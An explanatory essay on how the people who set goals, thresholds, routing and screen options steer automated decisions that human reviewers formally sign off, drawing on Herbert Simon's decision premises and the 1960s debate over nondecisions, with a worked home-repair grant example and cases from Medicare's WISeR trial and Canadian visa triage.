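# Decision Premises, Agenda-Setting and Human Sign-Off in Automated Decision Pipelines

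## What is a sign-off requirement, and who takes part in an automated decision?

A sign-off requirement is a rule that an output takes effect only after a named person, the reviewer, has approved it. Organizations attach such rules to automated decision pipelines, in which software carries out at least some of the steps that turn incoming cases (a visa application, a benefit claim, an insurance request) into outcomes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a common scheme that puts people in one of three positions. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at results in bulk. Sign-off puts the reviewer in the loop. The same work rates this as the strongest and slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when cases come too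 fast.

Many sign-off rules cover only refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), a design for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for a human but says it "may not reject anyone on its own". A similar rule applies on a much larger scale in a trial that began in January 2026 under Medicare, the US federal health insurance program. For the trial, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), assigned outside organizations in six states to check whether certain treatments meet Medicare's coverage rules, using software and clinicians. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician's medical review before one of these organizations refuses a request, and the agency's *WISeR Payment Methodology* lists that review among the trial's safeguards. Under the guide, clinicians are expected to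 help process requests in general, but the guide doesn't state that a clinician must review a request before it is approved.

A person approves every refusal, but someone else chose the score that sent the case to that person, the threshold that separated it from the cases that went straight through, and the two buttons on the screen. Even a careful reviewer who is free to disagree may work entirely within those choices. The framer is whoever sets the goals, categories, thresholds, options and information that the reviewer receives. In most pipelines, several people do this, and some of them will never meet a reviewer.

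### The grant office

In an invented example, a city receives 10,000 applications a year for home-repair grants. A model gives each application a score from 0 to 100. The city automatically pays grants for the 7,000 applications that score 60 or more. It sends the other 3,000 to officers, with a recommendation to refuse each one.

An officer can either confirm the refusal or pay the grant in full. Officers spend four minutes on each case, or 200 hours a year in total. They override the pipeline, which means they decide against its recommendation, in 5 percent of their cases, or 150 a year. The city pays 7,150 applicants and refuses 2,850, and an officer has approved each refusal.

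Even the word "refuse" on the grant officer's screen is there because somebody chose it. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, sorts visitor-visa applications by computer, and told a parliamentary committee in *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications". A Canadian officer who refuses a visa therefore starts without a recommendation to refuse, while a grant officer starts from a refusal and has to undo it.

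### Ten steps from goal to appeal

The goal comes first, and politicians, regulators or senior managers usually set it. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, call such a person the strategic decision-maker, as against the practical decision-maker who settles each case. Their running example is a public employment service. They write the strategic decision-maker's aim in choosing an algorithm A as

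F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

where g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society that somebody cares about (the change in women's unemployment, say), and each w is the weight that the statistic gets. The caseworker does not pick the weights. In the grant office, the city council would decide whether the money should go to the worst roofs or to the poorest owners, and the two goals produce different lists of winners.

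Data come next, often from people outside the agency. Under Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, software calculates each month's payment from wage figures that employers report to the tax office. Raso and Adelmant point out in *Bureaucracy* that staff in the welfare agency cannot correct errors in those figures. The data are then sorted into categories, such as what counts as income or as a repair. Program managers and form designers do most of this sorting, since applicants can only tick the boxes that exist. Front-line staff also do some of it, because the results of welfare software depend on how caseworkers describe applicants when they enter the data.

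A vendor or analysts build the model. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines IRCC's official impact assessment of its visitor-visa system alongside a peer review by Canada's National Research Council. The system uses decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple tests. The Council recommended experimenting with more complex models, but IRCC kept the trees because it could explain them better. Specialists alone chose explainability over possible gains in performance, and that choice affects every later application.

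A threshold is the score at which a pipeline treats a case differently. Managers usually set it, partly according to staffing. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) uses two thresholds on a predicted probability. Software decides the cases below the lower threshold and above the upper one, and people review only those in between. The grant office has a single threshold, and people review every case below it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking what software reads from financial documents, requires the expected review time for all cases below the threshold to fit within the available reviewer-hours. At four minutes a case, the grant office can review 3,000 applications in 200 hours. If a manager raised the threshold so that 4,000 applications went to officers,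 and hired no one, each application would get three minutes.

Routing determines which cases reach a person, and which person. Operations managers usually control it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on appointing competent reviewers. Its experiment covered one task and one model and observed no reviewers, so it provides evidence about how outputs are sorted but not about how well people review them. In WISeR, duplicate requests and requests with an invalid patient number end in a "dismissal", and nobody reviews them for medical necessity.

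A dispute over a British immigration tool gives more direct evidence that routing matters. The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool suggests which cases staff should take up next. A member of the public asked for details of the tool, and the dispute went to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's account of the process: rules pick out a wide pool of records, managers can narrow the pool to fit current priorities, and a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, with no target for acceptances or rejections. "The final decision always rests with the caseworker," the department wrote. But it also argued that the criteria should stay secret because people who knew them could get their cases ranked extremely low and so escape enforcement. If that is right,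 a low ranking can settle a case without any caseworker deciding it.

Whoever designs the screen, or the policy behind it, decides which options the reviewer has. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists four actions for a reviewer (confirm, correct, abstain, escalate), while the grant office allows two. A grant officer who wants to fund the roof but not the porch can't do so until someone else adds that option. Agencies can add options later. On 6 April 2026, CMS introduced partial approval for requests in which only some billing codes meet the criteria.

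Managers and software teams decide much of what goes into the case file that the reviewer reads. Since 2018, IRCC has used Chinook to condense visa applications into simplified views. The department maintains that Chinook makes no decisions. Das and colleagues report that immigration lawyers and advocates worry that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of reviewing the full application. IRCC also deliberately withholds the triage rules and the system's analysis from officers. This protects their judgment from the system's influence, but it also makes it hard for them to notice sorting errors.

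The reviewer acts only at the signature, and other people have usually set the conditions for that too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public algorithm register as leaving the final say to caseworkers. A participant from a civil-society organization noted that such an entry cannot show whether caseworkers are short of time, or whether one who departs from Avola's recommendation has to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The participant raised these as possibilities and had no measurements. The reviewer's employer can also have a financial stake in the decision. In WISeR, the reviewing clinician works for an organization that can earn a payment on a refused request, although CMS adjusts the payment for quality.

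Appeal is the last step, and lawmakers and the agency set its terms. A doctor or hospital whose WISeR request fails may resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The guide also describes how a provider can reach Medicare's formal appeals process: it delivers the treatment anyway, covering the cost up front, then bills Medicare, receives a denial and appeals.

### When the same person frames and reviews

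One person can hold both the reviewer and framer roles. In *AllotNet*'s design, the human who can veto a result also sets the model's weights. In Canada, IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that the rules for some automatic approvals come from officers alone, and that the rules for others, including the overseas visitor visa, come from officers and data analytics together. The officers who help write the visitor visa rules are presumably not the ones who sign off, since the department withholds the rules from the officers who decide.

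A pipeline can also make favorable decisions without a reviewer. IRCC issues some electronic travel authorizations with no officer involved. For visitor visas, software can approve an applicant's eligibility, but an officer still checks admissibility (whether something else bars the person from entering) and makes the final decision. According to IRCC's *Question Period Note*, this arrangement began in 2018 for online applications from China and India, and a third model extended it to all other countries in January 2022. Whoever approved that extension changed how applications from most of the world are handled without deciding any of them.

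Raso and Adelmant include even more participants: data providers (claimants, employers, caseworkers), co-deciders (officials together with their tools) and system designers. They argue that digital government spreads decision-making power among all three groups. "The framer" is therefore often many people, who may not agree or even know of one another.

### Power, responsibility and the right to decide

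Here, power means the ability to change outcomes. This working definition is narrower than the everyday meaning, but it lets us measure a person's power. We change what that person does, let everyone else respond as they normally would, and count how many cases end differently. Responsibility means having to answer for an outcome. The right to decide belongs to whoever the rules name as the decision-maker.

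The grant office shows that these can belong to different people. Its officers have the right to decide 3,000 cases and will have to answer for 2,850 refusals, while the manager who set the threshold at 60 doesn't sign any of the decisions. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which a human operator remains responsible for the final decision but the system shapes their judgment by shifting their attention and confidence. Raso and Adelmant note that officials in a dispersed system can also point to managers, technicians, software and databases when something goes wrong, and leave out their own part in it.

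The question is which changes outcomes more: what reviewers do or what framers do?

The 150 overrides, 1.5 percent of all applications, measure only how often officers departed from the recommendations they saw, so they do not settle the question. Measuring the framers' influence in the same way would require a second version of the office, with the threshold at 50, say, or a third button on the screen, and a count of how many applicants fared differently after the officers' review. A low override rate also does not prove that the reviewers are weak, since the model may have been right about the other 2,850 applications.

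There is also good reason to think that reviewers have real power. Tschiatschek and colleagues observe that if nothing constrains the people who make the final decisions, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the result, whichever algorithm is chosen. They then suppose that reviewers may alter at most a small fraction ε of the recommendations (in the grant office, 150 out of 10,000 would be an ε of 0.015). They prove that even with this limit, a strategic decision-maker who ignores the reviewers chooses the wrong algorithm in some situations. On a benchmark dataset, they also find that a limited number of changes can have a significant effect. The proof doesn't show that such situations are common, and the benchmark results may not carry over to a working office. Still, if all 150 overrides went to one neighborhood, the grant program would look quite different to the people living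 there.

Two theories that predate these systems are relevant to this question. Herbert Simon, who studied how administrators decide, held that organizations steer their members by setting the premises they use to make decisions. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who studied political power, held that people also exercise power by keeping an issue from coming up for a decision.

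## How does an organization steer a decision it leaves to someone else?

Managers rarely carry out their organization's work themselves. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) argued that senior people affect the result only to the extent that they influence the decisions of those who do the work. In a battle, for example, a major chooses a machine gunner's position and objective, and the gunner decides much of the rest alone.

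### Decisions as conclusions from premises

Simon compared making a decision to manufacturing a product, where specialists make the parts and somebody assembles them. A firm considering a new product needs engineers to work out what it will cost and marketing staff to estimate how many people will buy it. He called such inputs decision premises, meaning the facts and values that enter into a decision.

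A value premise is about what to aim for, while a factual premise is about how the world is or will be and can be a guess or wrong. *Herbert A. Simon*, Simonsen's (1994) lecture notes on the book, quotes Simon's example of a park foreman, whose value premises are standards of appearance and cleanliness and whose factual premises are budgets, work methods and unit costs.

A refusal in the grant office might come out of premises like these:

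- Value premise: the city should pay only for repairs that keep a home safe.
- Factual premise: this applicant wants to repair a porch, and the porch is not a safety problem.
- Conclusion: refuse.

An officer who takes both premises as given and reasons correctly will refuse. Nobody has to order the refusal, and the officer can truthfully claim to have worked it out, but whoever defined a safe home still had a large part in the result. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, an essay on Simon's book, quotes him as writing that "almost no decision made in an organization is the task of a single individual." Simon added that this holds even when one definite person has final responsibility.

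Premises usually leave part of a decision open, though. Simon preferred the idea of a premise to the sociologist's "role", because a role sounds like a script and people at work don't follow scripts. On his account, a role fixes some of the premises behind a person's decisions, and the person supplies the rest from their own information and personality. So an officer can think hard about a case and disagree with colleagues about it while they all rely on the same definition of a repair.

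Facts and values also come mixed together, and a threshold is a good example. The number 60 looks technical. But suppose that the score were the percentage chance that an applicant qualifies for a grant, and that the city paid everyone above the threshold and refused everyone below it, with no review. Let W be the harm of paying someone who does not qualify and R the harm of refusing someone who does. If p is the chance that the applicant qualifies, paying has an expected harm of (1 − p)W and refusing has an expected harm of pR. Paying does less harm when

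p > W / (W + R)

A threshold of 60 percent is therefore right only if a wrong payment is 1.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. At 65 percent, the ratio is about 1.86. A manager who raises the threshold to 65 percent to suit the budget adopts this new ratio, perhaps without ever having thought about it. Simon described a recreation administrator in the same position. The administrator never consciously weighs one objective against another, but if the program mostly offers athletics for teenage boys, it gives that objective a large weight in practice.

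### The zone of acceptance

Simon argued that people work from premises others chose partly because they accept authority. Following the management writer Chester Barnard, he said a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets a superior's decision guide his behavior "without independently examining the merits of that decision." The subordinate will do this only within a certain range, called the zone of acceptance, and disobeys beyond it. The size of the zone depends on sanctions, a term Simon used broadly to include habit, leadership and a sense of common purpose, which he thought mattered at least as much as threats.

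Authority in this sense can run up the organization chart as well as down. In Simon's example, an executive asks his secretary to decide about file cabinets and then accepts her recommendation without re-examining it, which puts him under her authority for that decision.

The grant officer can be in the executive's position. On paper, the officer has authority over the recommendation and may reject it. An officer who clicks "confirm" without considering the merits has accepted the authority of whoever built the recommendation. An officer who reads the file and agrees has not, but the city's records look the same in both cases. Some recommendations would also fall outside the zone. If the pipeline recommended refusing every applicant on one street, most officers would presumably stop and ask why, so framers can steer by recommendation only as long as the recommendations seem normal.

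Authority is one of five modes of influence that Simonsen draws from the book. Communication is another, and Simon was pessimistic about it. He complained that headquarters staff believe they have given advice once they have printed enough bulletins and put them in the right mail slots, when most bulletins change nothing. A pipeline avoids this problem by showing its recommendation on the screen as the officer decides, which makes it harder to ignore than a memo about porches.

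Training works, in Simon's phrase, "from the inside out". It can give people facts, a way of seeing problems, approved solutions or a set of values, so managers need to supervise them less. The criterion of efficiency requires people to reach a goal, whatever it is, with the fewest resources. In the grant office, this would mean pressure to finish a case in four minutes. Identification, the last of the five, is loyalty to a group. An officer who identifies with the grant office asks how a payment will affect its budget, while one who identifies with the neighborhood asks a different question.

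These modes can substitute for one another, which makes steering hard to spot from any single rule. If a city removed the word "refuse" from the screen but trained its officers to regard scores below 60 as weak, it might get nearly the same decisions.

### Intelligence, design and choice

In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon divided deciding into three phases. Intelligence, which he used in the military sense, means searching for situations that call for a decision. Design means inventing and developing possible courses of action. Choice means picking one of them. *Making Choices Rational*, a study of Simon's influence on organization theory and artificial intelligence, quotes a longer list from a 1987 paper by Simon and colleagues. That list starts with choosing which issues deserve attention, followed by setting goals, finding or designing actions, and finally evaluating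 the actions and choosing among them.

A signature belongs to the last phase. In the grant office, software does the intelligence work by picking out the applications that need an officer, and officers never get to decide anything about the rest. Whoever gave the screen two buttons did the design work, and the officer then chooses between them. A reviewer can return to the earlier phases only if the rules provide a way, such as a button for requesting more evidence or a right to propose a partial grant.

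Real decisions often don't follow three phases in order. *Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon's account with the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which problems, solutions and people drift around an organization and become attached to one another whenever a chance to decide comes up. That model may well describe a faculty meeting, but it seems a worse description of a pipeline, where the software enforces the order, so every application gets a score before it gets a reviewer. Simon's sequence probably fits automated decisions better than it fitted the committees of 1960.

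*Making Choices Rational* also challenges Simon's assumption that organizations change because individuals decide. It cites the management scholar Robert Burgelman, who found that Intel's strategy shifted through its internal rules and processes long before its managers formally decided on the change. If Burgelman is right, the point about signatures is stronger, because a formal decision can come even later in the process than Simon's phases suggest, when there is little left to choose.

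### Why a score carries less doubt than its evidence

The term "uncertainty absorption" comes from *Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993; first published in 1958). It means drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing on the conclusion instead of the evidence, which leaves the recipient with little to check it against.

A score can leave out doubts about the data behind it. Suppose two homeowners both score 58, but one submitted every document and the other left out the age of the roof, so the model filled in a typical value. An analyst who looked inside the model would trust the score from the complete application more. The officer sees only 58 in both cases, or only "refuse" if the screen doesn't show the number, so the analyst's doubt is lost without anyone concealing it. To recover it, the officer would have to open the file, notice the missing field and know how the model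 handles missing fields, all in four minutes.

Simon had good reason to want this kind of compression. He thought modern organizations have plenty of information and too little human time to attend to it. Simonsen reports that in a 1973 paper Simon offered designers a rule of thumb, which was to add a component, human or machine, only if it puts out much less information than it takes in. A model that turns a 30-page application into one number easily passes that test. The city saves attention by letting someone else draw the conclusions, and that person gains influence over what officers believe about the case. A better screen could show officers some of the missing uncertainty, for instance by flagging the missing roof age, but it would save them less time.

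The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Complex Organizations*, turned these ideas into a theory of control. Managers can give direct orders and watch whether people follow them, standardize the work with rules and routines, or shape the premises from which people reason. Perrow considered the last method the least obtrusive. Workers know when they have been given an order, but when they reason from a supplied premise, they experience the conclusion as their own and may defend it to an angry applicant with conviction.

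Perrow thought that control through premises matters most where work is hard to make routine, often near the top of an organization, so the grant officer is an awkward example. The two buttons and the four minutes are standardization, which an officer can see and complain about. The category "repair" and the score better fit control through premises, Perrow's third kind, because an officer could use both for years without thinking of them as anyone's choice.

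### Sorting the pipeline by premise

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann took the idea of decision premises from Simon and divided them differently. Programmes are criteria for deciding correctly, either goals to pursue or if-then rules. Communication channels settle who must hear from whom and who has authority. Personnel is also a premise, since an office that hires former auditors will decide differently from one that hires former social workers. According to Lukas (2022), in *Programmiertes Entscheiden*, the terms changed meaning when Luhmann borrowed them. Simon wanted to describe how people decide and to model it in software, while Luhmann based his account on legal decisions. Lukas thinks this legal slant makes Luhmann useful for automated decisions. It suits them in one respect, because a threshold is an if-then rule that doesn't depend on anyone's psychology.

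The ten steps of a pipeline can be sorted under both schemes, though some entries are debatable, especially where one step does two jobs.

| Step | What it fixes in the grant office | Simon's kind of premise | Luhmann's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Worst roofs first, or poorest owners first | Value | Programme |
| Data | Whose income figures count | Fact | Communication channel |
| Categories | What counts as a repair | Fact and value | Programme |
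| Model | Which applications look strong | Fact | Programme |
| Threshold | How strong is strong enough | Fact and value | Programme |
| Routing | Which officer sees which case, if any | Allocation of authority | Communication channel |
| Options | Full grant or nothing | Constraint | Programme |
| Case file | What the officer can read | Fact | Communication channel |
| Signature | The officer's training and loyalties | Fact and value | Personnel |
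| Appeal | Who can reopen a refusal | Allocation of authority | Communication channel |

In Simon's column, at least three of the steps before the signature contain a value premise, so it would be a mistake to treat the early steps as technical and the signature as the place for values. A city that responds to complaints by hiring better officers changes little, because that affects only one row in Luhmann's column.

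Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and used the estimate to sort people into three groups. The top group had an estimated chance of more than 66 percent of finding a job in the short term, the bottom group had less than a 25 percent chance over a longer period, and everyone else was in the middle group. The service planned to concentrate its expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. Advisers could move a person to a different group.

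The sociologists Stefanie Büchner and Henrik Dosdall studied this system in *Organisation und Algorithmus* (2021) and asked how an organization makes an algorithm's categories matter. A label such as "low chance" matters only because the service ties support to it. In Simon's terms, the estimate is a factual premise and the plan to favor the middle group is a value premise. Someone could reasonably accept the estimate but think that the people with the worst chances should get the most help. An adviser who moved a jobseeker from the bottom group to the middle would correct the factual premise for that person, but the service would still favor the middle group however many people advisers moved.

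### Moving the threshold from 60 to 65

The grant office example can show the effect of a premise in numbers. Suppose that 800 applicants score at least 60 but less than 65. Under the old threshold of 60, the city pays all of them automatically. If a manager raises the threshold to 65, these 800 cases go to officers with a recommendation to refuse, and the officers' caseload rises from 3,000 to 3,800.

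If officers override 5 percent of the 800 new cases, as they did with the old ones, they pay 40 and refuse 760. The manager has then changed about five times as many outcomes by editing one number as the officers changed through overrides in a year, which was 150. Officers have signed all 760 refusals.

The result depends entirely on the 5 percent, however. Let m be the marginal override rate, meaning the share of overrides among the cases whose recommendation changed. Then

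extra refusals = 800 × (1 − m)

If officers override half of the 800 new recommendations, the change causes 400 refusals. If they override all 800, the same people get grants as before, and the only effects are a longer wait for those applicants and more work for the officers. When m, the share that officers override, is about 81 percent, the change causes about 150 refusals, equal to the number of overrides officers ordinarily make in a year. If m is lower, the manager's one change affects more applicants than a year of ordinary overrides.

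An auditor cannot use the average override rate in place of m, because two offices can have the same average even if the threshold affects who gets paid in only one of them. In one hypothetical office, officers pay all 800 of the new cases and 150 of the old ones. They override 950 of 3,800 recommendations, or 25 percent, and the threshold has no effect on who gets paid. In another, officers pay 950 of the old cases and none of the new ones. Their average is also 25 percent, but the threshold has caused 800 refusals.

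m may be higher than the average because the new cases have the best scores in the officers' pile, and officers who judge on the merits should pay more of them than of the others. If m came out at 5 percent, officers might be following the label, or the score might carry very little information about applicants in that range. The calculation also assumes that outcomes for the old cases stay the same. Without extra staff, officers would have less time for each old case, and some of the 150 applicants they used to rescue could lose out as well.

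Even a low m doesn't prove that officers defer. Before the change, nobody examined these 800 applications. Some may be weak, and a careful officer would refuse them without any recommendation. To separate the effect of human review from the effect of the recommendation, the city would need a third version of the office, in which officers receive the 800 with no recommendation. Suppose that officers there refuse 300. Then 300 of the 760 refusals come from sending the cases to a person, and the other 460 come from the recommendation to refuse. The manager's change led to all 760 refusals, but only the 460 show officers deferring to a framer's judgment.

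### Power in the places that rules do not reach

In *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) take a seemingly contrary view. They argue that discretion collects wherever an algorithm's operation remains uncertain, and that more automation concentrates it there.

The sociologist Michel Crozier studied a state-owned industrial monopoly in France whose managers tried to govern everything by rule. But the machines kept breaking down at moments that no rule could predict, and only the maintenance staff could repair them. The rules had taken discretion away from most people in the plant, but the maintenance workers could still decide how and when to do repairs, as long as they appeared to follow the rules. This gave them a strong bargaining position with everyone else in the plant.

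Pääkkönen and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean something that nobody can predict or put a probability on. A 62 percent chance of qualifying is a risk, which software handles well. Whether a blurry photograph shows a roof or a porch may be uncertain in their sense, and somebody has to judge it.

Three cases from other researchers' work illustrate the argument. In US criminal courts, judges receive software predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. Many judges ignored, manipulated or openly criticized the scores, which they could do because legal tradition had no established way to treat that kind of evidence. In Los Angeles, an algorithm ranked homeless people for housing based on a survey. Agencies recorded the same applicants' answers differently, depending partly on the applicant's attitude and partly on the staff's ideas about how the system should work. On crowdwork platforms,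 where people do small online tasks for pay, software checks the work and workers cannot override it. Workers informally trade tips about which answers will pass.

Only the first case clearly supports the person in the reviewer's position. The Los Angeles staff had power because they entered the data, so they supplied factual premises. That fits Simon, who wrote that information flows through an organization in all directions and that front-line workers are often the only people who can find out the facts. The crowdworkers' discretion mostly brought them extra work, which Pääkkönen and colleagues describe as a burden the platform shifted onto them. The disagreement with Simon is therefore narrower than it first looks, because both views allow people far from the signature to hold power. Pääkkönen and colleagues add that the power may also lie far from the managers who think they set the premises.

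Uncertainty absorption also limits who can use uncertainty to gain power. Crozier's maintenance workers could use the breakdowns because they could see them. A model's prediction about an applicant may be very uncertain, but a grant officer who sees only "refuse" can't use that uncertainty. The analysts who repair and retrain the model can, so they resemble the maintenance workers more than the officer does.

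That suggests framers are likely to prevail where cases resemble one another, reviewers know only what the screen shows them, and departing from the recommendation takes time or effort. Reviewers are likely to prevail where they know something the pipeline lacks, or have recognized standing to interpret its output, as judges do. In the grant office, m might be 5 percent for ordinary applications and 90 percent for those where an officer has visited the house. Pääkkönen and colleagues want designers to find and cultivate places where reviewers can prevail, so that people can catch errors the software cannot.

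### Did Simon find any of this sinister?

Herbert Simon wrote openly that an organization takes some of its members' power to decide and replaces it with its own procedures, and he gave reasons for wanting this. If ten people build a boat together but each follows a different plan, the boat will probably be bad, and they would do better if they all followed the same mediocre plan. Fixing the premises of a decision also lets specialists contribute what they know to decisions they don't make.

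His third reason, and the most relevant to sign-off, was accountability. Simon argued that if a fire chief could decide that parks matter more than fire trucks, nobody could hold him responsible for fires. Lawmakers keep control of an agency by setting its main values and leaving the technical questions to its staff. On this view, the grant officer to worry about is the one who works from private values, because a homeowner's chances would then depend on which officer opened the file. A city council that sets the goal and expects officers to follow it is doing what voters elected it to do.

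Simon acknowledged that people who identify with their own bureau come to put its welfare above the general welfare, and he thought nearly any department head would be unfit to weigh the department's budget against the needs of others. But when critics blamed large organizations for alienation, he replied in 1997 that there was no evidence that alienation was more common than in earlier ages or that organizations caused it.

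*Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* objects that Simon assumes the members of an organization cooperate toward agreed objectives, when that cooperation is what needs explaining, and that he leaves out mixed motives and conflicts of interest. It mentions Boeing and Purdue Pharma as organizations whose decisions went badly wrong. It also calls his account of internal review, of which a sign-off requirement is one form, excessively optimistic.

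The objection seems right about what Simon left out, but the mechanism he described still works. Premises steer people whether they were chosen by an elected council, a manager protecting a budget or an analyst who never thought about it. His defense of the practice is strongest for the council, because voters can remove it, and weaker for a manager who settles on 65 without telling anyone. He also takes the organization's objectives as given, so his defense does little for a homeowner who wants the city to pay for wheelchair ramps. If the application form doesn't list ramps as repairs, the request never becomes a case for an officer to refuse.

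## How can power lie in keeping matters from being decided?

A count of refusals leaves out the requests for ramps that were never made. American political scientists spent much of the 1960s and 1970s arguing over whether gaps like this can be evidence of power. The dispute was about city politics and grew out of a book about New Haven, Connecticut.

### Counting wins in New Haven

Robert Dahl wrote *Who Governs?* (1961) to find out whether a small elite ran New Haven. In an earlier article, he had defined one person's power over another as the extent to which the first can get the second to do what they otherwise wouldn't. The social theorist Steven Lukes (2021) describes in *Power*, first published in 1974, how Dahl turned this definition into a method. Dahl took three areas of city politics (redevelopment, public schools and party nominations) and, for each decision, noted whose proposal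 won, whose failed and who had vetoed another's. He scored these as successes and defeats, and treated the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite was in charge.

Lukes criticizes this method, but he grants that it would have found an elite if one had been winning the decisions Dahl studied. In the grant office, the same method would start from the 3,000 signed cases. The officer's choice prevailed in all of them, including the 150 overrides, so the officers would appear to run the program.

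In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that Dahl had looked at only one face of power. They argued that people also exercise power when they build up values and institutions that confine public debate to issues that can't hurt them. One of their examples came from Dahl's own evidence on New Haven, where Mayor Richard Lee had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents concerned with redevelopment. The commission didn't initiate or veto any of Lee's proposals, and Dahl took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz pointed out that it might equally have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike.

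Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, answered that the commission's silence was only part of Dahl's evidence, and that by the early 1960s people in New Haven had come to see the commission as under the mayor's control. The silence alone is consistent with both explanations.

An override rate of 5 percent can mislead in the same way. Grant officers may rarely override because they defer to the pipeline. But the analysts may also have adjusted the model over the years until it recommended only what officers were willing to sign, in which case the officers would have a power that the override rate doesn't measure. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) discuss this possibility in *Decisions and Nondecisions* as the "rule of anticipated reactions", a term they took from the political scientist Carl Friedrich. They argue that if a president sends Congress only bills that most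 members already like, the fact that every bill passes doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Baldwin thinks Dahl's critics treated him unfairly. Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?*, and Dahl's general definition is broad enough to cover control of the agenda. Dahl once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. Baldwin reads the dispute as mostly about how to measure power. That seems right, and it makes the dispute more useful for pipelines, where an auditor has to choose what to count.

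### What is a nondecision?

Bachrach and Baratz used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues. It happens when a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the existing power relations among its groups or the instruments of force, alone or together, stop a grievance from becoming an issue that somebody has to decide. They distinguished this from deciding not to act. An officer who reads an application for a porch and puts it aside until next year has made a decision, whereas nobody has decided anything about the ramp.

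Bachrach and Baratz drew on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "organization is the mobilization of bias." He meant that any way of organizing politics makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Bachrach and Baratz described this bias as a set of values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that regularly benefit some people at the expense of others. The beneficiaries are often an elite, but Bachrach and Baratz cited opponents of the Vietnam War as people who had faced a bias that favored the majority. An application form that makes it easy to request a new roof but nearly impossible to request a ramp is a small example of the same bias.

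In *Power and Poverty*, their 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz listed several points at which a demand for change can die. Lukes quotes the list, and each item on it has a counterpart in the grant office:

- People never voice the demand. Homeowners assume that the city doesn't pay for ramps, so they don't ask.
- The demand stays covert. Neighbors complain about it to one another, but nobody at city hall hears them.
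- Somebody kills the demand before it reaches the place where people make decisions. A clerk tells a caller that a ramp isn't a repair.
- Officials wreck it while carrying out a decision. The council votes to fund ramps, and the form never gets a box for them.

The last item shows how broad the idea had become by 1970, since it covers a demand that the council has already heard and granted. The book also defined a nondecision as a decision that thwarts an open or hidden challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Wolfinger complained that on this definition the decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. He also noticed that Bachrach and Baratz, who had done their fieldwork in Baltimore, counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the grounds that it kept moderate and militant Black residents divided. If supporting a cause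 and blocking it can both be nondecisions, the word no longer distinguishes much. It is more useful when it means only the suppression of a demand or issue before it reaches the place where decisions are made.

### Two steel towns and the same smoke

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) is the main attempt to find evidence that power can keep matters from being decided. Crenson asked why many American cities had never made a political issue of their dirty air. He showed that neither the amount of pollution nor a city's social make-up fully explained why some cities took up the issue and others didn't. He then compared two neighboring Indiana cities that were equally polluted and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary didn't act until 1962.

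Crenson's explanation was that Gary had a single dominant company, U.S. Steel, and a strong party organization, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization. On his account, U.S. Steel hardly had to do anything for years, because people who might have raised the issue expected it to object. Because there was no decision, a researcher using Dahl's method would not have found one in which the company prevailed.

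The comparison is clever because East Chicago suggests what Gary would have done under different conditions. But two cities can differ in many ways that a researcher doesn't measure, and Baldwin raises the more specific problem that steelworkers want jobs as well as clean air. Lukes repeatedly assumes, in parentheses, that cleaning Gary's air would not have put anyone out of work, and Baldwin replies that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter." If clean air did threaten jobs, Gary's silence may have been a choice that its residents would have defended.

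Baldwin's point weakens the claim that U.S. Steel harmed the people of Gary more than it weakens the claim that the company had power over them. A town that stays quiet because it fears losing its biggest employer is responding to what the employer could do, even if staying quiet is a sensible bargain.

### Can anyone observe what did not happen?

Nelson Polsby, another defender of Dahl's approach, thought the idea was impossible to research. He wrote in 1963 that for every event there must be an infinity of alternatives that did not occur, so a researcher needs some way to pick out the ones that matter. He would count outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and failed to get, but he would not let outside observers choose outcomes that residents had shown no interest in, because the observers would then tend to find whatever they expected.

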